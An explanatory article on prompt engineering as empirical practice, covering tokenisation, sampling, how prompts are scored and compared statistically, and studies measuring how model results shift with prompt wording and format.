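# Prompt engineering as an empirical practice: how prompts are optimised and what this shows about brittleness in language models

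## What a prompt is and three ways it can be brittle

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising the text given to a language model so that it does a task better, without changing the model itself. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. In a chat window, that may be little more than one sentence. *Explaining prompt* (Rijo, 2026) lists what a commercial product adds: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, formatting rules and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Models keep no memory between calls, so a system can use information about a particular customer only if someone has put it in the prompt.

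Prompt engineering is largely trial and error. No theory reliably predicts which of two sensible wordings will produce more right answers from a given model, so people test both on examples with known answers and count the right ones. This testing has revealed a good deal of brittleness. A prompt that scores well can lose its advantage after a small change in wording, on fresh examples of the same task, or on a different model. These failures have different causes, but they are easy to confuse because each appears as an unexpected drop in score.

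### From text to answer

Language models compute with numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. A program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Anthropic's lesson *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." in different ways. Using one token per character produces 20 tokens, which is slow and takes a lot of computation to process. Using one token per word produces only four, counting the full stop, but requires a vocabulary that includes every rare word. The usual compromise splits "tokenizer" in two, for a total of five tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English.

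Spaces and capitals can change the numbers a tokeniser assigns to a word. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) put "Hello world!" through the tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got the numbers 9906, 1917 and 0. The number 1917 stands only for "world" in lower case with a space before it. An older OpenAI help page, *What are tokens and how to count them?*, shows one number for "red" in lower case in mid-sentence, another for "Red" in mid-sentence, and a third for "Red" at the start of a sentence.

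The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that places tokens with related meanings near one another (4,096 numbers is a common length), and combines these vectors using its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. They don't change while the model is in use. Out of the calculation comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$, the probability that it comes next is

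$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting known as the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are in contention, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leader to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts the leader to 51%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token until the answer is complete.

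Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers. Temperature 0 is meant to prevent this by making the software always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still vary at that setting. The main reason, according to a passage from it that Willison (2025) quotes, is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Batch size slightly alters how the computer rounds its sums, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

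Many newer models no longer let developers change the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says that any non-default temperature returns an error on Opus 4.7 and later models, and that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* describes the same restriction, and developers in a forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, reported it for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone comparing prompts on these models has to accept some random variation and measure it.

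### The parts of a prompt

The table below sets out a short prompt for sorting messages to an online shop.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System instructions | You sort messages that customers send to an online shop. The categories are billing, delivery and other. |
| Output format | Reply with the name of one category, in lower case, and nothing else. |
| First demonstration | Message: One of the two shoes is missing from my parcel. Category: delivery |
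| Second demonstration | Message: You charged my card twice in March. Category: billing |
| Question | Message: I sent the kettle back and still have no refund. Category: |

Demonstrations are worked examples of the task, and this prompt would still function without them. The output format matters because a program often checks whether the answer is correct. If that program accepts only "billing", it may mark "This is a billing matter" as wrong.

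*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with a similar structure to ask models to solve chess puzzles. The starting instruction was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", followed by formatting rules, an empty slot for demonstrations, the position in a standard text notation, the side to move and a list of the legal moves. The model had to return one move in JSON, a data format that programs can read, and an answer that broke the format scored zero however good the move. In the paper's notation, the model's answer is $f(x; \theta, p)$, where $x$ is the puzzle, $\theta$ the weights and $p$ the prompt. Prompt engineering changes only $p$, while retraining changes $\theta$.

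Developers usually send these parts as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds the request, the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies, and the tool role holds the results of programs the model has called. Roles and message boundaries are also marked with tokens, which OpenAI counts toward the length of a request. The model therefore processes a single sequence of tokens, and Rijo notes that nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data. In 2024 OpenAI researchers described training models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's instructions priority over text from a web page. Because models learn this ranking in training, they can fail to follow it.

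### Why wording can matter at all

To the person who wrote the sorting prompt, it would make no difference if the last line ended in "Label:" instead of "Category:". For the model these are two different inputs. Every token of the prompt enters the calculation, and so does every token of the answer so far. For a prompt $p$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

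$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Changing one token in $p$ can change every factor on the right, so two prompts with the same meaning need not produce the same probabilities. Training brings those probabilities closer together, because differently worded requests for the same thing tend to have similar continuations in the training text, but one has to measure how close they end up.

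Often the difference will be harmless. If the model gives "billing" a probability of 99%, a new label at the end of the prompt would have to shift the scores a long way to change the answer. If "billing" has 51% and "delivery" has 49%, almost any shift could change it. Long answers are more exposed than short ones, because a token that changes early becomes part of the input for everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents an extreme case in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Rounding differences in the first few tokens were enough to change the rest of the reasoning and affect accuracy. The prompt was identical in these cases, and a change of wording disturbs the calculation far more than rounding does.

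### From demonstrations to context engineering

Before 2020, adapting a language model to a task usually meant fine-tuning it, which is retraining its weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed how much of this a prompt could replace. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, without changing any of them. It compared prompts containing only an instruction (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), and as many demonstrations as would fit in the 2,048-token limit (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result was the best at the time for a model answering without documents to consult, including fine-tuned models. GPT-3 still performed poorly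 on several other tasks, including some reading-comprehension tests, however many demonstrations it had.

Researchers then found tricks for phrasing prompts. Rijo recounts that in January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google wrote a prompt containing eight worked examples that showed the intermediate steps of reasoning. With this prompt alone, a model with 540 billion weights reached the best accuracy yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ChatGPT came out that November, and by July 2025 its users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day.

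Meanwhile, researchers had begun to automate the search for good wording. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, name APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt, GPO and GEPA among the main prompt optimisers. These procedures propose many prompts, score them on labelled examples and keep the best. They search in very different ways, but their inventors all judge them by how much the best prompt outperforms the starting prompt.

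The latest shift concerns agents, systems in which a model works through a long task by calling tools in a loop. Each step adds material to the model's input, so the original instructions become a small part of it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) uses the term "context engineering" for managing the instructions, tool descriptions, documents and message history together. It advises looking for the smallest set of tokens that carries the necessary information. *Using GPT-5.6*, published later by OpenAI, reports that leaner system prompts raised scores on a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional, and they come from one company's workload, but they are some evidence that more instruction isn't always better.

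### Wording, examples, model

Let $A(p, D, M)$ be the share of examples in a set $D$ that a model $M$ gets right with the prompt $p$. A prompt can be brittle with respect to $p$, $D$ or $M$.

Dependence on wording is the change in $A$ when someone rephrases or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning, the examples or the model. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates demonstrations, such as a comma or a line break. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, could vary by 23% in either direction, and the choice of character could put any of the models they compared in first place. Anthropic's post on context engineering, dated one day earlier, suggests that exact formatting is probably becoming less important as models improve. The two claims are compatible, because Su and colleagues tested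 the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, while Anthropic was forecasting, without supporting measurements, what would happen with more capable models.

A prompt with fixed wording can also be brittle because it depends on the examples used to choose it. Someone tries many prompts on one set of labelled examples, the validation set, and keeps the highest scorer. That prompt may be better at the task, or it may just suit those examples. Scoring it on a test set, which played no part in the choice, can show which is true. *SPLICE* (2026), which presents an optimiser of the same name, reports a search on SST-5, where the task is to grade the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step scale. The search raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9, a gain of 5.9 points, but on the test set the starting prompt scored 56.2 and the chosen one 56.3. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization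 Helps* (2026) reports an edit that gained 0.8 points on the examples used to select it and lost 6.2 on the test set. Neither result requires the model to be sensitive to anything, because the search had selected prompts whose higher scores were due to luck.

A prompt's effect can also depend on the model, which can be tested by keeping the wording and examples the same and moving the prompt from $M$ to another model $M'$. Since $M'$ may be stronger or weaker overall, the fair comparison is between gains over the starting prompt. When Lesort and colleagues did this with their chess prompts, the one with the largest gain on the model it was optimised for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. They had picked each prompt for its score on the same 559 puzzles they used for the comparison, which inflates the gain on the prompt's own model but does not explain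 losses on others. However, a prompt optimised for a much weaker system, Jev 1.13, raised the average score of all seven others.

Part of the reason may be that some models use different tokenisers, so the same text can reach them as different sequences of tokens. Anthropic estimates that the tokeniser it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into up to 35% more tokens than the previous one did. Models also differ in what they do by default. Claude Opus 5 checks its work without being told to. Anthropic advises removing instructions to double-check that were useful with earlier models, because they make Opus 5 check too much.

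Marchenko and Somov took four optimised prompts that had significantly improved Google's Gemma 3 12B on the group of examples where it had been weakest, and ran them on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of them. Luck in selecting the prompts could explain why a gain disappeared, because a gain that was never real would fall back towards zero on a new measurement, but it would not explain a significant loss. Four prompts are a small sample, but for the two that did harm, the more likely explanation is that the search had fitted them to Gemma's particular mistakes.

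## Scoring a prompt and knowing the error in the score

An unexpected drop in score can come from the prompt or from the scoring. Before editing the prompt, anyone who wants to be able to tell the two apart has to state the task, collect examples with known answers, divide them into sets and choose a marking rule.

### The task and the examples

As part of stating the task, the online shop has to decide whether a message that complains about a late parcel and asks for the delivery fee back counts as "delivery" or "billing". Until it does, two people labelling the same messages will sometimes disagree, and a prompt will lose points when it agrees with the person whose labels aren't used for scoring.

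The labelled messages then go into three sets. A person or an optimiser may read the training set while writing prompts, to study the model's mistakes or to copy examples into the prompt as demonstrations. The validation set is for ranking candidate prompts, and the test set is for scoring the winner.

Prompt optimisers come with conflicting advice on how to split examples between training and validation. The documentation for DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning programs that call language models, says that 30 examples can be useful but recommends at least 300. For prompt optimisers, it suggests using 20% for training and 80% for validation, which it notes is often the opposite of what people do when they train neural networks. Comet's *define datasets*, the documentation of a rival optimiser, recommends 70 to 80% for training and the rest for validation. With 300 examples,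 Comet's split leaves 60 to 90 for ranking the candidate prompts, while DSPy's leaves 240. A score on 60 examples has twice the random error of a score on 240, so DSPy's split looks better when the candidates are close together. Comet also lists the test set as optional, but without one nobody can tell whether the chosen prompt is better or only scored well by chance.

### Four kinds of scorer

| Scorer | How it marks the sorting task | Typical error |
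|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply must be "billing" and nothing else | Rejects right answers in other words |
| Pattern extraction | A program looks for the text after "Category:" and compares it with the label | Misses the answer or misreads it |
| Log-likelihood | Software compares the probabilities of the three labels as the next piece of text | Returns a label even if the model would have written something else |
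| Language model as judge | A second model reads the reply and marks it right or wrong | Accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones |

Exact match and extraction take little computation, but their errors can be very large. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and asked them to end each answer with "Final answer:". They compared pattern-based marking with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems, pattern-based marking lowered the measured accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 30.4 points, nearly all of it because the program could not find the answer. On questions about a passage of text, Gemma 3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 28.7 points. The program found its answers but failed to match them to the reference answers, often because the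 model's answers were wordy.

Even when a pattern finds the answer, the scorer can parse it incorrectly. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a public scorer for school mathematics in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The paper points out that French and German use different separators from English. A German answer of "1.000", meaning a thousand, would become 1.

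Careful parsers do much better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) used one that tries several patterns in turn. In a manual check of 500 responses, it had extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The paper left unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, which is risky when comparing prompts. If one prompt produces more unreadable responses than another, leaving them out hides a real failure, and the two prompts are no longer scored on the same items. But if unreadable responses are counted as wrong, a prompt can gain points just by getting the model to follow the format, which can make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

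Log-likelihood scoring avoids both parsing and random sampling because the model writes nothing. But the first token of a reply may not be the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the letter of one option but chooses another.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted answers had a total probability of about five parts in a trillion. The scorer rescaled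 their probabilities to add up to 100% and returned an ordinary-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at ranking which answers would be correct. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" made them somewhat informative. Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling, which requires no labels, and treating a total below one half as a warning.

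A judge can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words. A good judge is accurate when it has a reference answer to compare against. In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen3 14B marked 93.6% of answers correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 73.3% for the patterns. But the smallest Qwen3 model marked only about half of the answers correctly on MMLU. Some judges are stricter than people and others are more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time, but it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Its marks would have put accuracy at 62.1%, against 72.0% from the human markers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested an assistant for student policy questions, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, while people gave 1.24.

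High agreement can be misleading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and corrected agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two markers who assign their labels at random in the same proportions. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Repeating the judgments does not reveal every fault either. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, yet it had a strong bias towards replies in one position. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two replies should therefore show it both orders.

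The effect of these errors on a prompt's score follows from two rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and $\theta$ the true accuracy. The expected score is

$$E[\hat{p}] = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. At a true accuracy of 60% it reports 66% on average, and at 90% it reports 84%. At 75% the two errors cancel. The judge thus shrinks a true gain of 30 points to 18. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

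$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

People have to mark a sample of the same answers to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, and those estimates add their own uncertainty.

The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between the things being compared. Fiedler (2026) measured judges by the denominator of that formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large reached 0.38 when it marked Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3 12B. In that case study, using one correction for both models could lead to high confidence that the worse model was better. Answers from two prompts to the same model should differ less than answers from two models, but a prompt that makes replies longer or changes their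 layout could still shift the judge's error rates, so it is safer to have people mark some answers from each prompt.

### The error in one score

Even a perfect scorer leaves an error, because the labelled messages are only a sample of those the shop will receive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger set that nobody sees. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole set. If a prompt gets 80% of 200 messages right, it is

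$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten messages from one customer carry less information than ten from different customers. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, was three times as large once the calculation allowed for questions that share a passage.

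It also leaves out the error from the choice of judge, which adding more items does not reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges marked 141 responses to safety tests. Differences related to the judges made up 73% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the judging prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

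### Comparing two prompts on the same items

Suppose the old prompt gets 154 of the 200 messages right and a new one gets 160, a gain of 3 points. Treating these as two unrelated scores gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the difference. But both prompts marked the same messages, so one can compare them item by item:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 142 | 12 |
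| Old prompt wrong | 18 | 28 |

The 170 messages on which the prompts agree contribute nothing to the gain. An unusually hard set of messages would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. The prompts disagree on 30 messages, the churn, and with $b = 18$ wins, $c = 12$ losses and $n = 200$ items the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{30 - \frac{36}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

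or 2.7 points. Pairing has cut the error by a third without a single extra label. Still, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.4.

McNemar's test checks the same thing using only the 30 messages on which the prompts disagree. If the prompts were equally good, each of these messages would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the exact version of the test as an ordinary binomial test. Thirty tosses of a fair coin split 18 to 12 or more unevenly about 36% of the time, so the p-value is 0.36 and the test cannot distinguish the gain from zero. A split of 21 to 9, which is a gain of 6 points, would have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

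A lopsided result needs fewer items to reach significance. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one, for a p-value of 0.04. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. This version compares $(b - c)^2 / (b + c)$ with a chi-squared table. For the shop's 18 to 12, it gives a p-value of 0.27, while the exact test gives 0.36, so the exact test is better when disagreements are few.

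With the same rate of disagreement, the shop would need about 1,300 messages with pairing, or 2,900 without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found a similar saving, with the paired test typically needing fewer than half as many questions. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown. People who tune prompts often work with far smaller sets, and a 3-point gain on 200 items is weak evidence that an edit helped, however sensible the edit looks.

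### Why one run is not enough

Some of those 30 disagreements may come from random sampling rather than the wording. The simplest check is to run the old prompt a second time and count the changes. If the two runs of the old prompt differ on 25 messages, 30 disagreements between the old and new prompts is little more than we would expect from chance.

Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how far apart two models' scores must be to reach a p-value of 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them. With one run and no pairing, the gap must be 11 points. Pairing reduces it to 8, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs do not count as new items, however. Ten runs on 200 messages give 200 averages, and treating the 2,000 results as independent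 makes the standard error far too small.

Whether to add more runs or more items depends on what one wants to measure. For estimating accuracy on MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for more questions and, once those ran out, more wordings. Most of the variance there came from the difficulty of the questions. In a paired comparison, much of that variance cancels, and Wang found that randomness in the answers then usually accounted for more of what remained. New labelled items reduce both kinds of noise. When no more are available, repeating runs is an easy way to improve the comparison.

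Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated sampling, unless that is the setting one wants to study. At temperature 0, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This turns the randomness within each question into a larger difference between questions, which repeated sampling cannot average away. The average score can also shift.

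Temperature 0 does not remove all the randomness either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined run-to-run variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* compared 12 hardware and software set-ups, always taking the most probable token. Messing cites a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine points from it.

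### "Please" against "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting Science Report 1* how much a single run can miss. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0. The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer and specified a format for the reply. The second prompt left out the format instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

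A prompt's score depends on how many of the 100 answers to a question must be right for it to count as a pass. Meincke and colleagues used three thresholds: all 100, at least 90, and at least 51. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o beat the 25% expected from guessing by 5 percentage points at the strictest threshold, 11 at the middle one and 22 at the loosest. The 5-point difference is not statistically significant. The strictest threshold suits work where no error is tolerable, and the loosest suits a system that asks several times and takes the majority answer.

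The effect of the format instruction also depends on the threshold. Without the instruction, GPT-4o scored 8.6 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 12.1 points lower at the strictest threshold. At 51 out of 100, the difference was 1.5 points for each model, in opposite directions and well within the noise. Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important, but their figures support a narrower claim, that the instruction made right answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions the models got right most of the time. Part of the effect could come from the scoring, because one misread answer in 100 is enough to fail a question at the strictest threshold but would rarely matter at the loosest.

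Politeness had large effects on individual questions. Compared with "I order you", "please" raised GPT-4o's share of right answers by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. The ten largest differences in each direction were all at least 22 points. Testing 198 questions would produce about two p-values below 0.01 by chance, so chance cannot explain 20 differences of this size. Part of the effect probably comes from near ties between two options, where a slight change of wording can change the answer.

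Over the whole test these swings largely cancelled out, but someone who tried the two wordings on a handful of questions could easily have concluded that either one was much better. For GPT-4o, the two wordings did not differ at the strictest threshold, and at the loosest "I order you" was ahead by 4 points (p = 0.065). For GPT-4o-mini at the loosest threshold, "Please" was ahead by 6.6 points (p = 0.006). That could be a real effect, but it was the only significant difference in six comparisons, and GPT-4o's difference at that threshold went the other way. Both were older models that answered without extended reasoning, so the swings may differ in size for current models.

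## Measuring how much results depend on wording

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results depend on the wording of a prompt. To measure it, researchers write many prompts that ask for the same thing, score each one on the same examples and see how much the scores differ. Comparing only two wordings, such as requests that begin with "Please" and "I order you", cannot show how much results depend on wording in general.

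### Spread, worst case and rank

Suppose the online shop tries three endings for its sorting prompt on two models and gets these percentages of right answers:

| Last line ends in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Category:" | 80 | 77 |
| "Label:" | 71 | 78 |
| "Type:" | 79 | 76 |

The spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest, is 9 points for Model A and 2 for Model B. If the shop will choose one wording and keep it, Model A is better because its best score is 80, against 78 for Model B. If each member of staff will write their own version, Model B is safer because its average is slightly higher (77.0 against 76.7) and its worst score is much higher (76 against 71). A benchmark that used only one wording would rank Model A first with "Category:" but second with "Label:".

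The spread has two weaknesses. It never shrinks as more wordings are tested, so a study with 200 wordings will tend to report a larger spread than one with ten. Part of the spread is also due to chance. If every pair of wordings disagreed on 30 of 200 messages, as the two prompts did in the earlier example, the best and worst of ten equally good wordings would still score about 6 points apart on average.

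All of these summaries miss changes that cancel out. Two wordings that each get 160 of 200 messages right could disagree on as many as 80 of them. A measure called PromptSensiScore compares wordings one question at a time instead. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the formula. For one question and $m$ wordings it is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|}{m(m-1)/2}$$

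where $Y_i$ is 1 if wording $i$ gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't. $S$ is the share of pairs of wordings that give different results. Its average over all questions is the churn between two randomly chosen wordings, as a fraction of the test set.

### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known measurements, which kept the words of the prompt the same and varied only capitals, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options. Its tool, FormatSpread, starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted layout. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the descriptor's capitals, the separator, the characters between fields, and whether a list is numbered with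 digits, letters or Roman numerals. Other rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as those with line breaks inside fields but none between them. For each task, the demonstrations and their order stayed the same.

Testing every layout would be expensive, since 320 formats on 2,500 examples would take 800,000 answers. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown odds. For each format $i$ it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy,

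$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + s_i,\ \beta + n_i - s_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples tried so far and $s_i$ the number answered correctly. The starting values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ centre the distribution on the accuracy of the original format. In each round the program draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples, and updates that format's counts. Weak formats soon stop producing the highest draw, so most of the budget goes to the strong ones. Halfway through, the program switches to looking for the lowest score. This method, Thompson sampling, needed only 5% of the 800,000 answers to estimate the spread to within 2 points.

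Sclar and colleagues applied the tool to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 76 points is an extreme case, the largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models were also sensitive to format. In a search over 320 formats, a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but Sclar and colleagues used a different scorer for its answers, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for LLaMA-2-70B.

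The measured spread depended heavily on the scoring method. For most of the results, Sclar and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever permitted answer it gave the highest probability. When they instead checked whether the model's written reply began with the right answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Part of the increase came from replies that matched none of the permitted answers. For Falcon-7B, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid replies was about 0.93, so the format largely determined whether the model gave a valid answer.

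Relying on a single scoring method can mislead, as one pair of prompt formats shows. The task was to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. When the scorer compared probabilities, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In the examples scored on written replies, the format with colons did better, with 61.2% accuracy against 33.2% without them. If both examples come from the same model, the scoring method determined which format looked better.

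Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with another format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. The ranking of formats differed between models too. If one format beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

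### Model rankings under hundreds of paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording as well. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and a person removed the 10 to 16% of paraphrases that were wrong. This left about 240 per task for LMentry, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They ranked 16 open models on LMentry and 11 on BIG-bench Hard, testing each paraphrase on up to 100 sampled examples. The study also included 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases and a smaller test of four OpenAI models, bringing the total to 39 tasks and 20 models.

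To measure whether the paraphrases agreed on the ranking, they used Kendall's W. Add up each model's ranks under all the paraphrases, and let $Q$ be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. With $m$ paraphrases and $n$ models,

$$W = \frac{Q}{Q_{\max}}, \qquad Q_{\max} = \frac{m^2\, n\,(n^2 - 1)}{12}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the value that $Q$ reaches when every paraphrase produces the same ranking. $W$ is then 1, and it is close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On the LMentry tasks it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, and on BIG-bench Hard from 0.63 to 0.87. Even on BIG-bench Hard there were large reversals. On one task, a model called T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

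Scoring may partly explain the gap between the two benchmarks. On BIG-bench Hard, where an answer had to match the reference exactly, Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt. If many failures come from answers in the wrong form, such an example should make the rankings more stable. But the tasks and the number of models also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

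Some single-word edits had very large effects. One exercise asked for a word that "excludes" a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. These scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one test per letter of the alphabet. Flan-T5-XL's rise from 5 correct answers to 21 is far too large to be chance, but with so few tests, a difference of 10 or 15 points could easily be.

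Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers who will build one prompt into a product use a model's best score across prompt wordings, and that companies presenting a new model use the average. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a best score of 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%.

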